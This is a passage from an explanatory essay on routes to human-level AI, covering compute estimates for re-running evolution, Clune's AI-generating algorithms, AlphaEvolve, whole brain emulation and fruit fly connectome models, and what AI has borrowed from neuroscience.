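Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, so about 80% of that time has passed. With seven hard steps, 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as ours did, and with twenty, only about 1% would. Hundreds of hard steps are practically ruled out. But the method can't show how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to a person with one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the people who open every lock in time, a lock that normally takes a million years will seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour.

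Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. This gives some reason to expect that an AI that matched a chimpanzee's general ability would not need a long series of near-impossible inventions to reach human level. It is weak evidence that progress would be fast, because a step can be easy by evolution's standards and still take engineers decades.

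### The cost of running evolution again

Even if evolution wasn't lucky to produce intelligence, copying the process might take far too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much would be needed to simulate every nervous system that took part. They leave out the billions of years before nervous systems, reasoning that an engineer with a computer and a power supply doesn't need to reinvent the cell.

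They begin with insects, of which about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons in the world. This is deliberately generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. (Humans before farming contributed less than a millionth of that.) Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so to repeat their history in one year, the computer would have to run each neuron a billion times faster than life:

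10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons × 10 for other animals × 10⁹ for speed = 10³⁴

The total number of operations is that number multiplied by the operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, and by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷. The number of operations per neuron depends heavily on how much detail matters.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for the whole simulation | Total over one year |
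|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic behaviour in each part of the cell | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure fits their inputs, but the lower one seems a thousand times too small.

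The largest training runs of 2026 use far less computing than this. Michael Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, quotes *New York Times* figures of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The research group Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The least demanding simulation in the table would take about 300 trillion times as much computing as GPT-6 Astra. Even the published lower figure is 300 billion times as much.

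In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom thought another century of improvement in ordinary computers would not close the gap, because a tenfold improvement took almost seven years. Training runs have grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, they would reach the bottom of the table's range in about 21 years and the top in about 35. But much of the growth has come from spending more on each run, and nobody could keep multiplying their spending at that rate for two decades.

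### Why the estimate could be far too high or too low

Evolution is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. It selects for other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and often against larger brains, which use more energy and take longer to mature. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of this waste, but can't say whether that would shrink the search by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

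A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, estimated that the largest saving over evolution would come from gradient training, the method behind deep learning. Evolution changes an organism's genes at random, and the only feedback is whether the organism does better or worse. Gradient training calculates in one pass how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Its advantage could grow in proportion to the number of weights, and the participant put it at up to ten orders of magnitude. Faster fitness tests might save another five, if an hour in a carefully designed environment revealed as much about a person as a lifetime does in nature. Better-chosen mutations might save a few more.

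If all these guesses held and the savings didn't overlap, they would total perhaps 17 orders of magnitude. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the table's figures ranges from about 14 to 25 orders of magnitude, so the savings would close it only if fairly abstract models of neurons are good enough. The participant gave more than a 1% chance that a clear theory of evolution would have made the project practical even in 2014, and called this "quite a frightening prospect".

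Gradient training has since produced very capable systems with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. This supports the idea that designers can do much better than blind search. But the comparison overstates the designers' advantage, because language models learn from text written by people, whom evolution had to produce first.

The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only brains and leaves out the animals' bodies and environment, which nature provided but a simulation might have to compute. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that artificial evolution would need a realistic world, and think a simpler one designed to reward abstract reasoning might even work better. If it needed realism down to the level of particles, the computation would be infeasible. Using robots in the real world wouldn't solve the problem either, because they would have to live and reproduce in real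 time, and the process might take millions of years. If human intelligence depended on luck, engineers might have to simulate a vast number of planets to be sure of getting it once.

Another participant in the reading group thought the whole calculation dealt with the easy part. Somebody would still have to invent a series of tests that only general intelligence could pass, and more computing doesn't help with that. Nobody knows exactly which pressures favoured general intelligence over specialised tricks in our ancestors.

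### Clune's three pillars

Clune regards evolution as proof that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence, but he wants to find out which of evolution's ingredients mattered, so that nobody needs "a planet-sized computer". His AI-generating algorithm has three pillars, one for each thing people now design by hand.

Animal brains consist of many modules with intricate wiring, which would be daunting to design. Clune proposes having a program search for such architectures. The search takes a lot of computation, but so did training deep networks in 2010.

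One way to search for learning algorithms is to have an outer process train a network on many tasks and reward it for learning new tasks quickly rather than for doing well on any one of them. Evolution did something similar when it produced brains that learn within a lifetime. Neural networks tend to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones, and Clune's group used this approach to address the problem. In their system, ANML, some neurons control how much others can learn. The system coped with a sequence of 600 tasks.

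Clune considers environments the hardest pillar. Rewarding whatever scores best on a test of intelligence gives a search nothing to work with at the start. In an example he borrows from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone tries to breed intelligent life by giving IQ tests to bacteria, which would all score zero. Later on, a score can also lead the search into a dead end, because the route to a major invention often seems to lead away from it. The microwave oven came from radar, but engineers who set out to heat food faster would not have started there.

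So Clune would reward variety as well as success. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the goal and keeps whatever behaves in a new way, and it has solved problems on which goal-driven search got stuck. Later algorithms keep the best solution of each type, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one, and let a solution from one type replace the best of another if it does better there. Clune's obstacle-course program POET works similarly, but it can only generate more obstacle courses. To get past that limit, his group trained networks to generate training data. In one experiment, the data looked meaningless to people, but another network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from it than from real examples.

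These are small demonstrations, and a program that teaches digit recognition is very far from one that generates general intelligence. Clune still thought in 2019 that this path was more likely than hand design to produce general intelligence first, though he was very unsure. He expected hand-designed systems to be more useful for some time, but thought learned ones would then overtake and "rapidly far exceed" them, as happened in computer vision. If he is right about the speed, AI would be more likely to pass human level quickly on this path.

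### Language models as a source of mutations

By 2025 researchers had found that using a language model to suggest changes works much better than making random ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that evolves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores the results. The system gives a language model some of the best programs so far and prompts it for an improved version. It runs that version, keeps it if it scores well, and repeats the process.

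AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. The evolutionary part helped, since the system did worse when the language model always had to start from the original program.

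Clune helped apply the idea to AI agents themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, takes its name from Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program but drops the requirement for proof. Each agent is software built around a language model, and it edits its own code to make a new agent. The system then gives the new agent a programming test. It keeps weaker agents too, because their descendants may do better. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software faults the best agent could fix rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the system improved how the agents used their intelligence more than the intelligence itself.

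Both systems keep evolution's population of candidates and its selection of the best, but the rest is engineered. People choose the goal and write the test, and a model trained on an enormous amount of human code proposes the mutations, so they are not blind. This makes the systems poor evidence that re-running natural evolution would be computationally feasible. They are better evidence for the version of the argument about difficulty, in which designers copy the useful parts of evolution and replace the slow ones.

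It is less clear how such a search would behave near human level. One participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* expected artificial evolution to give good warning, because it has to measure every candidate's intelligence to select among them. Others replied that a search running at computer speed might pass human level before anyone looked at the scores, or that the measure might be too vague to show it. This disagreement is about passing through human level quickly. Skipping that level entirely seems less likely by this route, since evolution usually works through small changes to what already exists.

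An uneven set of abilities is more likely. Natural selection acted on everything that affected survival, while AlphaEvolve and training on automatically checked answers improve only what a program can score.

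## Experiments in copying whole brains

Re-running evolution would take far more computing power than anyone has, but whole brain emulation only has to copy something evolution has already made. The people copying it might not need to know how the brain works, just as someone who can't read Russian could copy out a Russian novel by hand if they could see every letter clearly.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew on a 2007 Oxford workshop to work out what copying a brain would involve. They distinguished a simulation, which only has to produce the right results, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal processes as the original. Much of the argument over recent fruit fly experiments is about whether researchers have built an emulation or a simulation.

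### Three steps and eleven levels of detail

The first step is to scan the brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. This would destroy the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would be hard to scan a living one in enough detail. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop participants thought each point in the images should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

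Software then has to turn the images into a model. It follows each neuron from slice to slice, correcting for distorted or missing images, and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. It also has to estimate from the images how each cell and synapse behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom treated this as an open research question, because an electron microscope shows much more about a cell's shape than about its chemistry.

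The last step is to run the model by updating the state of every part many times a second. The emulated brain also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but these would take only a small fraction of the computing power.

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between 4 and 6. The table gives the estimates for emulating a human brain at normal speed.

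| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory, in terabytes | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Every neuron's signals and every connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Electrical state of many small compartments in each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also about 100 chemicals in each compartment | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

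The level 5 figure assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing about 1,000 operations per time step, with 10,000 time steps a second. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, so a machine about fast enough for level 4 already exists. Level 5 would take about ten thousand Frontiers. On Sandberg and Bostrom's more optimistic trend, $1 million would have bought 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2019, but Frontier cost hundreds of millions.

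A full set of images of one human brain would take up about a billion terabytes, 100,000 times as much as the finished level 5 model. The software would therefore probably have to trace the neurons as it went along and discard most of the images.

The plan assumes that brains have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that details below some level can be ignored. Computers have it, because a program depends only on whether each current in a chip counts as a 1 or a 0, not on the slight variations in it. Turbulent water doesn't, because the smallest eddies affect the largest. If brains are like turbulent water, a model at level 4, 5 or 6 will go wrong however good the scan is. Nobody can settle by argument whether they are, so the roadmap recommends emulating small nervous systems at several levels of detail and comparing the emulations with the originals.

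It also proposes a good test for the first emulation of a snail or an insect. Researchers would train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

### Mapping the fruit fly

For a long time the best available map of a nervous system was of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers had charted by 1986. A map of the fruit fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons, followed in 2023. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes.

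The map is incomplete at the level of synapses. The software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, so fewer than half of them link two neurons on the map. When the researchers compared this map with an earlier partial map of another fly's brain, the strong connections and the number of cells of each type largely matched, but neurons in the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells, varied a good deal. One fly's map is therefore a decent guide to flies in general, but to copy a particular fly with its memories, researchers would have to scan that fly.

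The 2024 map covered only the brain. Two larger maps completed in 2026 include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes a map of a female with about 160,000 neurons, which 155 people spent about 39 person-years correcting. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. This map has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took 44 person-years, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. Google Research calls it the largest brain map to date in *A connectomics milestone*.

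Including the nerve cord matters because it contains a large part of the machinery that moves the legs, and much of a fly's behaviour doesn't start in its brain. In the female map, the neurons that control each body part mostly take their input from sensors in the same part, through short local loops. Neurons running up and down the neck coordinate these loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation supervise them. The researchers inferred this from the wiring and did not measure it.

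The male map also suggests roughly how accurate a copy might have to be. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ in form between the sexes, and 12% have different wiring. These differences are enough for males and females to respond quite differently to the same stimulus. A copying process that got one connection in ten wrong could easily lose differences of that size.

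### Eon's fly and the 91% figure

A map doesn't do anything until somebody adds rules for how the neurons behave. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used almost the simplest rules available. Each model neuron has a voltage *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input *g*, which fades unless other neurons keep firing:

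d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20 ms

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises *g* in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. An inhibitory neuron lowers *g* by the same amount. A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to rest. All 127,400 neurons in the model follow the same rules. The 0.275 is the only number the researchers adjusted, and they did not train the model.

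They then switched on the neurons that detect sugar. In a real fly, sugar makes a motor neuron lift the proboscis, the tube through which the fly feeds. The same motor neuron fired in every run of the model. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's wiring.

The model also made some correct predictions that nobody could have made just by looking at the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite the grooming neuron, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. It also correctly predicted that a class of taste neurons thought to attract flies to salt would instead discourage them from extending the proboscis.

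In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a similar brain model in a simulated body. The Decoder reported the announcement under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Other sites, including Nexithon Technologies in *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), repeated the figure of "91% behavior accuracy" for the simulated fly.

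Eon's technical account contains no such figure. The 91% comes from the 2024 study, in which Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions and found that 91% agreed with their experiments. That model had no body, and its predictions were about things such as which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs in order to feed, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately Eon's fly walks or grooms.

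The 91% figure makes even the bodiless model look better than it is. Of the 164 predictions, 106 came from a single experiment in which the researchers used light to switch on one type of neuron at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which may be the source of the claim in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. But only 14 of the 106 types made real flies move the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87% of them. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report 84% accuracy without that experiment, which is still good for such a crude model.

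Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company joined the brain to a body. The software repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons, so that stepping on sugar activates taste neurons in the leg.
2. The brain model, with about 140,000 neurons, works out the response.
3. The software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body and converts their activity into simple instructions, such as how sharply to turn.
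4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to brush virtual dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The brain model doesn't directly control the body's 87 joints. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Nexithon's statement that Eon trained nothing on fly behaviour is therefore true of the brain model but not of the leg controllers.

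Eon acknowledges other shortcuts. The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The fly's simulated visual system affects behaviour so little that Eon calls it "decorative". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. By the roadmap's definition, this is closer to a simulation than an emulation, although it includes a real animal's wiring.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

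Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a deliberately absurd version of the same kind of experiment. They connected a simulated fly body to a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs. Signals from the fly's senses went into the worm network. A separate artificial network took the output of the worm's motor neurons and moved the fly's legs. The researchers trained this second network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to earn more reward.

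The result walked very much like a fly, but the researchers call it "biologically meaningless", as they intended. The journal *eLife* published a reviewed version in August 2026, rating the evidence as solid but asking for more extensive analysis.

It worked because the trained network needed only varied signals that depended in a regular way on what the body was doing, and these did not have to come from a fly's brain. Training could then find a combination of them that moved the legs properly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that even 300 neurons are enough for this.

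Lifelike behaviour is evidence that a brain has been copied faithfully only to the extent that an unfaithful copy would have behaved differently. If a worm's wiring produces fly-like walking about as well as a fly's wiring does, the walking is not evidence that a fly's brain has been copied faithfully.

This undermines Eon's demonstration more for some behaviours than for others. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to rule this out. According to the article, Eon also used reinforcement learning to connect the brain to the body, whereas Eon describes using hand-set links and pre-trained leg controllers. On either account, the connectome contributes little to the realistic leg movements.

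The simulated fly's eating when it touches sugar is better evidence. That response runs through the circuit that failed in 99 of 100 shuffled versions, so a random brain probably wouldn't reproduce it. But it is a short reflex, and Eon's team already knew which neurons to read. Shiu accepts that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

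Other tests would be more demanding. Cowley suggests checking whether a randomly wired brain can do the same things, and Eon could run that comparison with the body it already has. Researchers could also silence a neuron in the model, predict the effect, and check the prediction by silencing the same neuron in a living fly, much as Shiu and colleagues did before the model had a body. The roadmap's memory test would be harder to pass by accident, because a trained interface would not contain what one particular fly had learned.

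### What a wiring map leaves out

Some of the 2024 model's failures come from things a connectome doesn't record. One neuron type, named Phantom, makes flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted that it would do nothing. Phantom is inhibitory, and the researchers suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron that otherwise suppresses the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to silence. Real neurons often fire at some background rate, which images of dead tissue don't show.

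Another type of neuron, Usnea, has a strong effect on feeding that the model also missed. When the researchers blocked a gene that neurons need to make certain signalling chemicals, the flies behaved much as if Usnea had been switched off. Usnea may therefore work partly by releasing chemicals that act beyond its synapses, and a map of synapses would not include them.

A more general problem is that Shiu and colleagues estimated the strength of each connection by counting its synapses and assuming that all synapses were equally strong. Real synapses vary in strength, depending partly on the receptors in the receiving cell. The model also relies on another program's predictions, made from the images, of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. It leaves out the direct electrical connections between some neurons.

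Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that researchers still lacked detailed electrical recordings from its tiny neurons. More recent experiments, which Shiu and colleagues cite, found that anatomy alone does not predict very well how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system.

The most serious omission for anyone hoping to reach general AI this way is plasticity, the process by which connections change with experience. A scan captures the connections at one moment. To keep learning, an emulation also needs the rules by which they change, and these may differ between types of synapse. A short video of an emulated fly doesn't require these rules, but an emulated accountant who could never remember a new client or a change in tax law would not count as human-level AI, however good the scan. The roadmap therefore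 counts an emulation as human only if it has the full human capacity for learning, even if it isn't meant to copy a particular person.

### From flies to mice and people

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Compared with adult fly brain | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 1/460 | 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,000 | 1/46 | 2023 |
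| Adult fruit fly brain | 139,255 | 1 | 2024 |
| Mouse brain | About 70 million | 500 times | One cubic millimetre, 2025 |
| Human brain | About 86 billion | 620,000 times | None of the whole brain |

The male fly map took 44 person-years for 166,700 neurons. At the same rate, a mouse brain would take about 18,000 person-years and a human brain about 23 million. The human estimate doesn't account for human neurons being larger and having many more connections. That is too much work to do by hand, so the emulation route depends on AI that can trace neurons with hardly any human correction. Progress in engineered AI should therefore also make brains easier to copy.

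Mice are the next target. Allen Institute's *The digital brain* describes a map, released in April 2025, of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about one five-hundredth of the whole. The map combines the wiring with a record of the neurons' activity. This is more useful for emulation than wiring alone, because researchers can check a model's predictions against recordings from the same tissue. According to the business site Startbase, Eon also hopes to emulate a mouse next.

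Researchers could simulate very large networks long before they could map them. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about the size of a human brain, on 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Storing the connections would have taken too much memory, so the program generated them whenever it needed them instead of copying them from a real brain.

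The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram launched in Switzerland in 2005, aimed for much more biological detail. By 2008 it was modelling a column of cortex with about 10,000 realistically shaped neurons and 100 million synapses on a supercomputer with 8,000 processors. In 2015 Markram's group published a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex. They had estimated most of the connections statistically from samples rather than tracing them in any particular rat.

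Markram also led the Human Brain Project in its early years. This European programme began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros and aimed to simulate the whole human brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its management and narrow focus, and the project shifted towards shared data and software. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, and Blue Brain closed the following year. Both projects produced tools that neuroscientists still use, but they lacked measurements of real brains that faster computers couldn't supply. The fly researchers got further by starting with a map of the fly's brain.

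Some of the newest projects model the brain without first mapping its wiring. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a "digital twin" of the part of a mouse's brain that processes vision. Researchers recorded neurons while mice watched film clips, then trained an AI model on the recordings. The model could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos.

Stanford now plans something similar for people. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten research campaigns, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced, while researchers record their brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner and sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*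 (2026) reports that the scientists expect to spend five years collecting data, and that there are doubts about whether the model will be feasible or useful.

Neither method can distinguish individual neurons across a whole living brain, so the result will be engineered AI trained to predict brain activity, not an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) found neuroscientists divided over whether such models will help them understand how brains work. The digital sphinx is also a reason for caution, since a trained model can match what a brain does in familiar situations while working quite differently inside. Such a model could still be medically useful, because a doctor may only need the prediction to be right.

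### Whether emulation could arrive suddenly

Copying a brain could produce human-level AI suddenly, even if mapping progresses slowly. Engineers usually find a good AI design through a series of systems that each work a little better, whereas someone copying a brain starts with a design that already works. If the copy contains a serious mistake, such as the wrong rule for how synapses change, it may produce only noise or something like a seizure. Correcting the mistake might then allow the same emulation to talk, plan and do the job of the person whose brain it copies, without passing through intermediate levels of ability.

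How suddenly a copied human brain arrived would depend on which problem researchers solved last. If that was computing power, copied animal brains would give plenty of warning. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the computing power needed grows with the number of synapses. They estimate that the hardware for a mouse brain would be affordable 11 to 19 years before the hardware for a human brain, and the hardware for a macaque brain only three to five years before.

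There might be much less warning if the last thing missing were knowledge. If scanners and computers were already good enough for a human brain, but nobody understood plasticity well enough to make even a mouse emulation learn, the discovery that fixed the mouse emulation might soon fix the human one too. Investment would probably make the jump to human emulation more abrupt. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that investors can easily pay for more microscopes and computers but can't so easily buy understanding, and that if large investment arrives only after the basic problems are solved, it will go into scaling up methods that already work on small brains.

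The fly experiments are some evidence that brain emulation isn't all-or-nothing. Shiu and colleagues' model treats every neuron alike, uses a guessed strength for every synapse and leaves out most of the chemistry, yet most of its predictions were right. Living brains also keep working despite a fair amount of damage. A poor emulation of a human brain might therefore be slow, forgetful or confused rather than useless, and improve gradually. But the fly model's successes mostly involve short paths from a sense organ to a muscle. Small errors could do much more harm in a long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the ones before it, and nobody has yet emulated a brain that can reason.

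Even the most abrupt arrival of brain emulation would bring AI up to human level, not past it. A faithful copy would share the original person's weaknesses as well as their strengths, so it would not have the uneven profile that engineered AI might have. If researchers scanned the best physicist alive, their first working emulation would still be within the human range, near the top in physics and possibly near the bottom in an unrelated skill such as cooking.

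## What AI has taken from brain science and whether closer imitation helps

Most researchers who look to the brain for ideas about AI take one idea, adapt it to their computers and keep it if it works, with no plan to copy a whole brain. Some of the most successful AI methods owe little to brains, and image recognition has recently improved while becoming less brain-like. This makes the brain-inspired route look less like the natural way to general AI than it would if AI had improved each time it became more like a brain.

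### Borrowed ideas and how engineers changed them

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a switch that turns on when its combined input reaches a threshold. Six years later the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. In a survey of neuroscience and AI, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) count both ideas among the foundations of the field. Modern networks still add up weighted inputs and learn by changing the weights. But a real neuron sends brief pulses whose timing can matter, while an artificial one usually passes on a number.

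Artificial neurons leave out much of the detail of biological ones. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay on why people learn from less data than AI does, reports that Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The essay adds that much of this detail may do nothing useful, just as describing the physics of a transistor takes 22 parameters even though a computer only needs the transistor to be on or off.

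Convolution comes from research on vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at one angle in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a larger area. A convolutional network also looks for small local features and combines them into larger ones. Engineers made the network use the same weights at every position in the image, so whatever it learns about edges in one corner applies everywhere. A brain can't share weights this way, so the visual cortex needs separate detectors for each place.

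Reinforcement learning owes more to psychology than to anatomy. Experiments on conditioning suggested that animals learn most when a reward surprises them. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, turns that surprise into a number:

surprise = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) is the total reward the program predicted, *r* is the reward it has just received, *V*(*s*′) is the total it predicts from its new situation, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program predicted 4 points, received nothing, but reached a position worth 10. With *γ* at 0.9 the surprise is 5, so the program raises its estimate of the earlier position. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine cells in monkeys behave roughly as this formula predicts, so neuroscience borrowed from AI too. The main change is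 that a program usually has a single score that somebody chose for it, whereas animals have hunger, pain, curiosity and other drives.

DQN, the Atari program that Shanahan watched, also stored recent experiences and replayed them many times in random order to learn from them. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus often fire again in the order they fired during the run. DQN's designers noted the resemblance, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already proposed replay in 1992 as a practical way to reuse data. A more recent program, EfficientZero V2, uses two ideas that resemble the brain's. It replays old experiences and reinterprets them using its latest model of the game. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours' play of each. But on *Private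 Eye* it scored 100, against nearly 70,000 for a person.

### What engineers did without

The methods behind language models owe much less to neuroscience. Backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient training, sends signals backwards through a mirror image of the forward connections and then updates all the layers together. Nobody has found a clear equivalent in the brain. Neuroscientists have proposed more realistic learning rules, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that none matches backpropagation on large networks. These rules cope with problems that cells have and graphics chips don't, such as noise and slow communication, so engineers have little reason to switch.

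The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, compares the pieces of a text with one another to determine which are relevant to each other. Its inventors called this attention. Shankar and colleagues later saw a similarity to the brain, but that doesn't mean the design was borrowed from it. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe the transformer as a design for the parallel processing that graphics chips do well.

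The training data may be the least brain-like aspect of a language model. The model learns to predict trillions of words that people wrote, whereas a child hears far fewer words, usually when the people and things they refer to are present.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of the problem. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later, and in computer vision. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

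Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later it gets in the way. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computing.

Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", such as a grandmaster's account of choosing a move, though people often take his argument as one against imitating brains. Such accounts aren't neuroscience, and if somebody discovered the rule by which the cortex learns, it would be exactly the sort of general method he recommends. His argument counts against copying the contents of an adult mind, such as its ideas about space or other people, and convolution has survived because it builds in so little of that content.

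Sutton's lesson bears only indirectly on whether AI could skip human-level ability. He says breakthroughs come from a rival approach after the favoured one stalls, which could mean a sudden jump. But in speech recognition the change took decades, and progress that depends on cheaper computing would probably be about as steady as the fall in price.

### The case for learning more from brains

Anthony Zador and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, argue that AI has concentrated on abilities special to people, such as language and chess, and neglected those people share with other animals, such as moving about in an unfamiliar place. They want researchers to build artificial animals and compare their skills with those of living ones.

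Energy is one reason to study brains. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3 megawatt-hours in eighteen years. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 1,300 megawatt-hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because one trained model can serve millions of users, while every person has to learn from scratch. Shankar and colleagues think that neuromorphic chips, which compute only when a pulse arrives, could cut energy use by orders of magnitude.

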